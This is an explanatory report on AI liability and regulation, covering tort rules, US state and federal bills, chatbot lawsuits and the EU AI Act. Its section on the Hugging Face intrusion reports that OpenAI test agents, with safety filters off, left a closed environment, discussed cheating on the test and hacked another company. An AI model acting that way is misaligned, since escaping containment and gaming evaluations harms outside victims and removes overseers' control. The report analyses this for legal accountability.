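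| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to society | Expected damages under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime, which costs it $60 million including expected damages, compared with $75 million for the advanced regime and $205 million for the comprehensive one. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced regime if it expected a court to accept that regime as reasonable care, because it would pay $50 million and owe no damages.

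Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give the developer a significant reason to adopt the comprehensive regime, but on his numbers that reason seems too weak. The comprehensive regime costs $190 million more than the basic one and can save the developer at most $50 million in damages. Yet the Hand formula requires it, because moving up from the advanced regime costs $150 million and prevents $800 million in expected harm. If the court insisted on the comprehensive regime, the developer would go back to the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Negligence therefore outperforms strict liability in this example only if the court requires less safety than the formula does.

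### Why companies may avoid looking for risks

A company that investigates a danger creates evidence that its opponents can use in court. An internal report showing that its model can help with attacks makes causation easier to prove, and evidence that managers knew this could justify punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks the threat of liability therefore discourages developers from studying and disclosing risks. But a careful investigation can also help a company show that it acted reasonably.

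Companies in other industries have good reason to fear how juries will react to such reports. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion to six people who were burned when their Chevrolet Malibu caught fire after a crash. The evidence included a 1973 memo in which a General Motors engineer estimated that deaths in fuel fires cost the company $2.40 per car. A judge later cut the award to about $1.2 billion.

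For *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave nearly 500 people eligible for jury service accounts of fatal accidents and asked what damages they would award. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the lives it would save. The mock jurors tended to punish such a company more severely than one that had done no analysis. A company wasn't protected by placing a higher value on each life, which seemed, if anything, to increase the award, perhaps because it gave jurors a larger number to start from.

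The participants answered individually about invented cases, whereas real jurors deliberate and hear from lawyers on both sides. Still, the finding counts against the hope that liability will make companies use the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm. The participants treated the comparison itself as evidence of callousness, so a company might conclude that it is safer not to write the calculation down, or not to do it.

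Replacing negligence with strict liability would only partly help. Proof that a company knew about a danger could still lead to punitive damages, and evidence that its model caused an injury would become more damaging, because the company could no longer defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care. Strict liability could also favour riskier releases. If a company lets people use a model only through its own computers, an attacker may be identifiable from its logs. If it publishes the model's parameters, victims will find it harder to trace an attack to that model. Under negligence, the company at least risks a jury finding that publication was careless.

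These incentives are particularly worrying in AI because society depends on a few developers to discover what their models can do. Liability can even make a company more reckless after a disaster. A developer that expects damages to bankrupt it might rush out a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it couldn't pay for any further harm anyway.

Ramakrishnan considers how legislatures could correct this. They could make a developer pay extra damages if it had injured someone and had failed to investigate or disclose the harm. Directors could be personally liable for a catastrophe if they hadn't hired independent experts to look for the risk. He doubts that such changes would be enough, because under any liability rule, evidence of harm can cost a developer money.

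He concludes that governments urgently need ex ante regulation, which would give independent experts or officials the legal power to check that developers are investigating and reducing risks. In a 2024 newspaper article, he had called tort law the best way to regulate AI. He suggested then that stricter regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging.

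Unexpectedly, Ramakrishnan, a tort scholar, calls for regulation, while the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, is asking states to give victims a right to sue. In his article, Ramakrishnan mostly sets aside justice between victim and developer because he thinks preventing harm may matter far more when the risks are gigantic. But the two disagree less than this suggests. Ramakrishnan would keep lawsuits as a backstop, since regulators can lack expertise or become too close to the industry, and the Future of Life Institute also supports mandatory audits.

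Audits could also make lawsuits more effective. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy about testing and safeguards makes it difficult to verify developers' safety claims and to establish liability after harm. It proposes systematic safety documentation, drawing on practice in fields such as nuclear energy and aviation software. If the law required the company in the release case to keep such records and let an outsider inspect them, the company couldn't protect itself by choosing not to look, and the hospital's lawyer could use the records to start building a case.

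## Frontier AI liability in bills and courts

Legislators have tried both to extend and to limit developers' liability for catastrophes. California came closest to a new law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047 but the governor vetoed it.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations in training and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care not to create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant:

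- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime for a person;
- other harms of comparable severity.

The bill borrowed its duty of "reasonable care" from negligence law, but aimed to make catastrophes less likely. The attorney general would have enforced the duty, and victims would have gained no new right to sue. The hospital in the release case could only have cited a violation as evidence in an ordinary negligence claim.

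Earlier, stricter drafts would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" of safety and certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and would have let the attorney general seek penalties before anyone was hurt. In August 2024 legislators changed the standard to reasonable care and removed the perjury provision. They also limited civil penalties to violations that had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations, the attorney general could ask a court to order a developer to stop but couldn't seek a fine.

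The amendments moved the bill from regulation before harm occurs towards deciding liability in court afterwards, as Anthropic had requested. The company then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

In the release case, the amended bill would have given the company little financial reason to act early. If the company had used $1 billion of computing power to train the model, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10% of that, or $100 million, while the precaution costs $400 million a year. The attorney general could also have sued for damages, but the judgment-proof problem would have remained.

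The bill's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Many opponents feared that developers would stop publishing model parameters if they were liable for what other people did with them.

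Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it regulated models by size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. These objections are mostly outcome-centred because they concern whether the bill would have covered the right risks. A year later he signed SB 53, a transparency law.

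### A liability shield in Illinois

In 2026 Illinois legislators considered SB 3444, which would have excused frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". The bill defined these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It covered models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power. The protection applied only if a developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

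OpenAI backed the bill, arguing that it focused on reducing serious risks and would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed it. The bill did not become law, but Illinois did enact its audit law, SB 315.

In the release case, the shield could have removed the company's incentive to prevent harm once the harm became catastrophic. A jury could find the company negligent for refusing the precaution. But recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk, and the company could argue that a 1 in 1,000 chance falls short. If that argument succeeded, the company would owe nothing for a $1 trillion attack but would still owe damages for a negligent release that led to $900 million in property damage, which is below the threshold.

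SB 3444 took its catastrophe threshold from outcome-centred bills but used it to keep cases out of court. A legislator concerned mainly with outcomes might accept this if the published reports prevented more harm than lawsuits do. But a company could accurately report the 1 in 1,000 chance and release the model anyway.

The RISE Act, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Senate, would grant narrower immunity. It would protect a developer when a professional, such as a doctor, makes an error while using its product, unless the developer committed fraud or knowingly misrepresented the product. The patient could still sue the doctor, whereas under SB 3444 the hospital in the release case might have been able to sue only the attacker.

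### Chatbots as products, and their output as speech

Courts have dealt much more with chatbots than with catastrophic harm. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had spent months talking to one of the company's chatbots, which played a fictional character. Garcia argued that the app was a defective product, and the company argued that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

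In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that she treated the app as a product because Garcia's claims concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed. A failure to check users' ages, for example, is a design problem, unlike an offensive opinion from a fictional character. The judge said she wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech under the First Amendment, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech.

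The companies and Garcia agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury or appeals court had considered the case. The ruling doesn't bind other judges and decided only whether the claims could proceed, but it is still influential. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent*, published by the law firm Dickinson Wright in November 2026, cited it as evidence that courts are "starting to" treat AI products as products for liability purposes.

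The dispute in *Raine v. OpenAI* is also about causation. Matthew and Maria Raine filed the suit in a California state court in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months before he killed himself. They claim that ChatGPT was defective and that OpenAI was negligent. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, and says that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke the company's terms of use. A jury could accept that ChatGPT is a product and still find for OpenAI if it believes this account.

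The distinction between design and expression could also decide a case about a large attack. Suppose the model in the release case wrote the attacker's code. The company might argue that the code was expression, as Daniel Bernstein did about his encryption program. The hospital would do better to argue that the company designed the model without an adequate filter.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger a wrong answer about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own answer. A Canadian tribunal rejected this defence and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

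### From chatbot cases to federal bills

The chatbot deaths led directly to the AI LEAD Act, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced as *S. 2937* (2025). Durbin had previewed it at a hearing where three parents testified about chatbots that had harmed their children. The bill would settle by statute that AI systems are products.

Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* lists four grounds for suing a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability. For defective design, the plaintiff would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative design was feasible. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue within four years. A business that deployed the system could usually be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent, unless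 the business had substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it.

The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. It centres on accountability because even one injured person can sue for a remedy. It also applies to lawsuits over harm that occurred before it passed, which could raise due process concerns for developers, according to Mondaq.

*Durbin, Hawley, Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists among the bill's supporters the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and Encode AI, an advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 1047. Hawley also used more than one framing. In the same week, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require the Energy Department to test and approve advanced systems before deployment, according to the magazine Reason (2025).

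Senator Marsha Blackburn combined the two approaches in the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft released in March 2026. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026) describes claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty that would cover physical injury, property damage, financial loss, harm to reputation and psychological anguish. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", a victim wouldn't have to prove that a better one existed. That would help in the case that worries Weil, where nobody yet knows how to make a model safe. The draft would also fine developers of advanced AI at least $1 million a day for failing to take part in mandatory federal evaluations, whether or not they had harmed anyone.

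Neither text would completely replace state law. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and would let states keep stronger protections that fit the bill's principles. Blackburn's draft would preserve generally applicable law, including ordinary tort law. In her September article, *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (Blackburn, 2026), she still urged Congress to act on AI and wrote that enacting her framework earlier would have helped with the new threats. Her main example by then was an attack by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

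### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be closed off from the internet. Several hundred agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, though no person had told them to attack the company. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to cheat on the test, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

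The incident doesn't raise some of the hardest problems in the release case. The victim, Hugging Face, is a known company, and investigators traced the attack to OpenAI's agents. The investigators' reports would give Hugging Face much of the evidence of causation that the hospital would struggle to find.

A negligence claim by Hugging Face would probably depend on whether OpenAI breached its duty of care. The lawsuit described below alleges that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous hacking, and Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* adds the allegation that it then supervised the agents poorly. OpenAI could reply that it had to turn the filters off to measure what the agents could do. That is a fair reason, but testing without filters makes other precautions more important. According to Bot Mutiny's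 *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, a few days before the attack. If this is true, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected an escape.

Hugging Face might still recover little from a negligence claim, because the cost of investigating a breach may count as a purely financial loss. Products liability would also be hard to apply, since the model mainly responsible for the attack was for internal research.

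Hacking laws cover financial losses but require proof of a particular state of mind. Under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, someone who loses at least $5,000 can sue a person who intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. As Dickinson Wright points out, intent is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its AI agents were doing. The agents' recorded reasoning, some of which described their conduct as unethical, doesn't solve this problem. An influential summary of American agency law treats a computer program as its user's instrument, not as a legal agent. This means OpenAI can't blame the program, but also that it is difficult to attribute the program's "knowledge" to the company.

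A California statute in force since January 2026 bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim, including knowledge where the law requires it, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability. OpenAI therefore can't avoid responsibility simply because its agents acted alone, but the statute doesn't make it strictly liable for what they did.

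The incident would fall below the large-harm thresholds, since nobody died and there is no evidence of damage near $1 billion. SB 3444 would not have given OpenAI immunity for it, and the Future of Life Institute's model bill would probably not have made OpenAI strictly liable.

### A lawsuit without the victim

Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action, but the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. The chipmaker Nvidia, an OpenAI supplier, had recently agreed to buy Hugging Face. But OpenAI had worked with Hugging Face to resolve the breach, and a company may reasonably prefer cooperation to years in court.

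LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer crime law. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's claim that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The first obstacle is LASST's right to sue, since the agents didn't hack LASST itself. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the attack instead of doing other work. In a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association that had diverted 200 to 250 hours of staff time. The court said such work must serve an existing mission and be separate from the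 lawsuit. LASST's claim is therefore plausible, although OpenAI can argue that explaining AI incidents to the public is LASST's ordinary work.

Private plaintiffs can't collect damages under this law. LASST, a safety group, wants an injunction, a court order that would stop OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, including through its agents. Whitmer told Lotz that he hoped an order would lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models. He also wants legal mechanisms that trace harm by AI agents to a responsible person or company. LASST is using a traditional legal claim to pursue both accountability and prevention.

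OpenAI could comply with a narrowly worded order without changing much. If its agents escaped again without the company's knowledge, it might not have violated an order against "knowingly" accessing computers. An order that required particular safeguards would do more, but a judge would then have to decide which safeguards work.

On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a Florida court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". He also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The order would work somewhat like a licence. If the court granted it, a single state judge would decide whether a frontier developer could continue its work, with no specialist agency to do the testing.

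The attack on Hugging Face is the kind of near miss for which Weil would have courts award punitive damages. But a court can't award them if the injured company doesn't sue, and large technology firms that depend on each other may often prefer not to.

### Two proposals after the attack

Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill is meant to address the lack of human intent when an agent hacks, and it sets different standards for the companies that build agents and those that run them. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to provide reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would apply to operators that knowingly run an agent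 that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, so it had reason to know that they might be able to hack. Under this bill, a case like Hugging Face's would depend mainly on whether the safeguards were reasonable, much as in a negligence case. The criminal penalties couldn't apply to the July attack, because the U.S. Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. They might also be too severe for some future cases. Keith reported in *Panel* (2026) that experts at a congressional event in October warned against assuming that a developer has criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

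Hawley argues for liability on grounds of accountability. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that at a Senate hearing on 30 September he declined to say whether AI threatens humanity and said that whoever makes a product recklessly should answer for the damage. Such liability would give victims a remedy, and Hawley also predicted that companies would take more care in training if they expected to be liable. At the same hearing, Chris Painter, president of the safety research organisation METR, asked for more public information about capabilities, safeguards and incidents, according to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*. That information would help people learn from an incident even if nobody sued.

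On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their agents. The proposal's aim is accountability to third parties such as the hospital in the release case, which never bought or used the model. Negligence law already lets third parties sue, so the proposal's value depends on how much less they would have to prove.

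| Proposal | Who could sue | Harm covered | Standard | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Individuals, state attorneys general, US attorney general | Physical, property, financial, reputational and psychological | Defective design, failure to warn, breach of warranty, strict liability | Introduced September 2025, not passed |
| Blackburn's draft | Individuals, state attorneys general, US attorney general | Much the same | Negligence, strict liability, breach of warranty | Discussion draft from March 2026 |
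| AI Agent Accountability Act | US and state attorneys general, to stop violations; civil and criminal liability also apply | Damage or loss from hacking | Developers: no reasonable safeguards despite reason to know of the danger. Operators: knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes harm | Announced October 2026, not passed |
| CLAIM Act | People harmed by AI agents, including third parties | Harm caused by agents, including hacking | Meant to make third-party claims easier than they are now | Discussion draft from October 2026 |

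Unlike SB 1047 and SB 3444, the four proposals don't confine their liability rules to catastrophes, so they would let courts act on small harms, which are much more common and which a developer can afford to pay for. Crowell & Moring expects the new Congress to focus on cybersecurity because of the recent breaches, and that focus may help the two proposals about agents.

Developers can also shift liability through contracts while Congress debates. Dickinson Wright describes a large AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its system's mistakes. The AI LEAD Act and Blackburn's draft would both make some such terms unenforceable.

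### Europe keeps one directive and drops another

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to win compensation when someone's fault had led an AI system to cause harm. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output unless the defendant proved otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

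The EU had already adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles the question that the judge in *Garcia* had to work out herself. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. These rules address the usual problem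 for an applicant or patient, which is that the company has all the records.

The directive does much less to address catastrophes, because only natural persons can claim under it. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not damage to property used only for work. Neither Hugging Face nor the hospital in the release case could claim. A patient injured because the attack shut down the hospital's equipment might be able to, if she could show that the model was defective. Most of a $1 trillion loss to businesses would fall outside the directive.

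The withdrawn proposal would have covered companies as well as individuals, so it could have helped the hospital. It would still have required fault, and its strongest disclosure rules applied only to high-risk systems. Without it, businesses have to rely on each country's negligence law.

Member states can also let a developer avoid liability under the revised directive if scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. That defence could matter a great deal for frontier models, whose makers are still learning how to test them. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so someone injured by an older model would have to sue under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

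## Product safety and fundamental rights in the EU AI Act

The Product Liability Directive helps people who have already been injured by a defective product. Other EU laws try to keep dangerous products off the market, and the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies their method to artificial intelligence. Unlike the product-safety laws on toys and lifts, the Act also aims to protect fundamental rights.

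### How a product gets its CE mark

Under EU product safety law, a toy for a two-year-old must not have loose parts that the child could choke on. This is an essential requirement, which states a result and lets the maker decide how to achieve it. Harmonised standards, which private European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request, fill in the detail. The toy standard describes a small cylinder, roughly the size of a young child's throat, that no loose part may fit inside. If the maker follows the standard, the authorities presume that the toy meets the requirement. The maker can use another method, but then has to show that it works.

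Before a toy goes on sale, its maker carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the legal requirements. Makers can often do this themselves, but for some products an outside organisation called a notified body must take part. The maker then attaches the CE mark and can sell the toy anywhere in the EU. National market surveillance authorities inspect products already on sale and can order a maker to fix or withdraw them.

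The AI Act uses the same steps. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, compare its risk tiers to a traffic light. The Act bans a few practices such as social scoring, regulates a list of high-risk uses, and leaves most other AI to voluntary codes. The high-risk list includes systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or public benefits, such as the scoring system in the benefits case. The essential requirements for these systems cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

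The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, much as the safety researcher in the release case does. But it applies this definition to violations of rights as well as to injuries, so it is open to Kaminski's objection that risk regulation works poorly for harms that are hard to quantify. She and Selbst add that the Act arguably treats some remaining harm to rights as acceptable when people adopt AI.

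### Why the EU chose product law

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they give it no general power to protect fundamental rights. However, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it harmonise national laws to improve the internal market. Companies would have struggled to sell the same AI system in 27 countries with different rules, so a product law suited this legal basis. The Act's first article accordingly lists the functioning of the market and the uptake of AI among its aims, alongside a high level of protection for health, safety and rights. Kaminski and Selbst therefore warn against reading the Act solely as an example of European precaution.

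The EU had decades of experience with product safety law. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that this experience will help, but notes that the Act covers AI in every sector, while product safety enforcement is organised sector by sector. It also notes that the Act covers fundamental rights as well as the usual concerns of health and safety.

Rights are much harder to standardise than physical hazards such as choking. Suppose a hiring system shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women. A traditional American rule of thumb treats this as a warning sign because the women's rate is less than four-fifths of the men's. EU equality law has no such threshold, and an engineer can't discover one by testing. A standards committee that chose one would be making a decision about equality, and few of the people affected would know about it. Kaminski and Selbst call the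 Act a "legal exoskeleton", hard law around a softer interior of technical standards, and they think this structure threatens both the Act's substance and its legitimacy.

### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 put duties on the companies that make AI systems and the organisations that use them, but it gave people assessed by these systems no right to complain. The EU's data protection authorities criticised this omission within two months. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that affected people "have no rights, and almost no role in the AI Act". In November 2021, more than 100 civil society groups asked for impact assessments, explanations and remedies.

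National governments in the Council of the EU accepted part of this in December 2022. Their version let anyone send a complaint to a market surveillance authority, which would handle it under its own procedures. The European Parliament went further in June 2023. It wanted people to have the right to take the authority to court and to get an explanation of a decision. It also wanted almost every organisation that used a high-risk system to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The final text included part of each of Parliament's proposals.

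| Provision | What it does | Who pressed for it | What Parliament wanted but didn't get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 27, fundamental rights impact assessment | Certain users of high-risk systems must work out in advance whom the system could harm and how | Civil society groups, academics, Parliament | A duty on private companies in general |
| Article 85, complaints | Anyone can report a suspected breach to a market surveillance authority | Data protection authorities, civil society groups, the Council, Parliament | A right to challenge the authority in court |
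| Article 86, explanation | A person can ask what part a high-risk system played in a decision that harmed her | Civil society groups, Parliament | An explanation of the input data as well |

Article 27 covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The agency in the benefits case would have to describe who might be harmed, how officials will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It would then send the results to the market surveillance authority, but wouldn't need approval to go ahead. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) contrasts the Act with environmental laws that force a decision in public before a project starts. It regards the impact assessment as one of the few places where the Act addresses rights, and says the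 duties that "bite hardest" are those an auditor can check.

### The chapter on general-purpose models

Product safety law works best when the maker knows what the product is for. Kaminski and Selbst point out that the Act's core structure assumes that one organisation builds an AI system and another uses it for a particular purpose. This assumption fails for a model that can write a children's story or code for a cyberattack.

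The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models. The Council's version of December 2022 added some, but developers could avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions. In *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute asked legislators to remove this loophole, which would have let developers give up responsibility with a standard disclaimer. The Future of Life Institute, which focuses mainly on catastrophic risk, had also wanted the Act to cover general-purpose systems. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the gap hard to ignore. A year later, France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving these models to codes of conduct, but the final deal imposed binding duties.

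Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which broadly means models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act, has systemic risk. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which partly addresses Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047 that smaller models may be just as dangerous.

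Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware from attackers. These duties still apply if a provider publishes a model's parameters under an open licence.

A Code of Practice explains how to comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the EU published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the duties some other way. Two of its three chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third, on safety and security, is for developers of the most advanced models. Those who sign it agree to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test the model against that limit and report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises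 them.

The Code requires every signatory to the safety chapter to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Early drafts also included large-scale discrimination, but the drafters later took it off the mandatory list despite protests from civil society groups. Signatories still have to consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

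In the release case, the company would have to assess the chance of an attack and justify its safeguards, but it wouldn't need a licence. It would still choose its own limit, so it could decide that 1 in 1,000 was acceptable. However, the AI Office could demand the evidence, test the model and restrict it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This exceeds the precaution's annual cost of $400 million only if turnover is above about $13.3 billion, so losing access to the European market is probably the bigger threat.

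This chapter is mostly about preventing large harms, but it also makes the company accountable to the AI Office in Bovens's sense, because the Office can question the company, judge its answers and impose consequences.

### One hiring system, three positions

Suppose that in 2028 a software company starts selling a system that ranks job applications, and a private supermarket chain uses it to decide whom to interview. A woman applies for a job there after six years at home with her children. The system ranks her near the bottom, and the chain rejects her.

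The maker of a hiring system has most of the duties under the Act. It must look for bias in its training data and try to correct it, keep technical records, write instructions for employers, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. It then assesses its own compliance. No notified body takes part, so nobody outside the company has to check the system before it gets its CE mark. The maker also registers the system in an EU database and monitors it after sale. If testing shows that the system ranks applicants lower for career breaks, and that this mostly affects women, the maker has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A market surveillance authority could later disagree, order a correction and impose a fine of up to 3% of turnover.

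The employer must follow the instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to overrule it. It must also tell applicants that it uses the system. Article 27 exempts most private employers, so this one doesn't have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, though a public hospital using the same software would. If the employer suspects that the system is dangerous or discriminatory, it must stop using it and tell the maker and the authority.

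The applicant can ask the chain for an explanation under Article 86. The chain should tell her what the system did and the main elements of the decision, for instance that recruiters read only the top 40 applications and that the system ranked her 212th because of her career break. She can also complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority has to take her complaint into account in its work, but it doesn't have to decide whether the chain treated her unlawfully, and it can't give her an interview or compensation.

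She needs other laws for those. If a machine effectively made the decision alone, the GDPR lets her contest it. She can also sue for sex discrimination, and if she establishes facts that suggest it, the employer has to prove that it didn't discriminate. Those facts have always been hard to get. In *Meister* (2012), the CJEU held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything could count against the employer. Article 86 may therefore be most useful for starting a case under equality law.

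### Where the two traditions conflict

Almada and Petit (2025) argue in *The EU AI Act* that the Act could fail because product safety law and fundamental rights law have different structures. Product safety law usually requires a type of product to be safe enough for its likely users, so it normally accepts some rate of failure. Rights law is concerned with whether someone wronged a particular person and whether there was a good enough justification, and an acceptable failure rate doesn't settle either question.

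The argument draws on three themes from the literature on law and technology. The first is the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the law. A conformity assessment checks a system against standards that may have taken years to write, and the EU's AI standards were already late before the Act's main rules started to apply.

The second is the regulatory lens, meaning that the category a law uses affects what its enforcers notice. Almada and Petit described a similar problem in an earlier working paper as a mismatch between means and ends. An inspector trained to find defects would notice a hiring system that crashes, but might miss one that works as its maker intended while steering women away from well-paid jobs.

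Their third theme is institutional path dependence, the tendency of institutions to keep working as they always have. A market surveillance authority that has spent decades on toys and lifts may approach AI the same way. Governments can reduce this problem by giving the job to a different body, since the Act doesn't require them to use their existing product safety authorities.

In one version of their abstract, Almada and Petit warn that the Act may deliver too little product safety and too little rights protection. Nobody can test this yet, because the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027.

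Kaminski and Selbst question the Act's more basic choice to treat AI systems as products rather than bureaucratic processes. A toy is finished when it leaves the factory, but a benefits system includes more than its software: it also includes the eligibility rule, the caseworkers who enter the data, the official who reviews the score, and the appeal. In the Dutch childcare scandal, a model that passed every test would still have sent families into a repayment system that ruined them. An administrative lawyer would ask who approved the repayment rule, whether the public had a chance to object, and whether a court could strike it down, and a CE mark on the software does not settle any of these questions.

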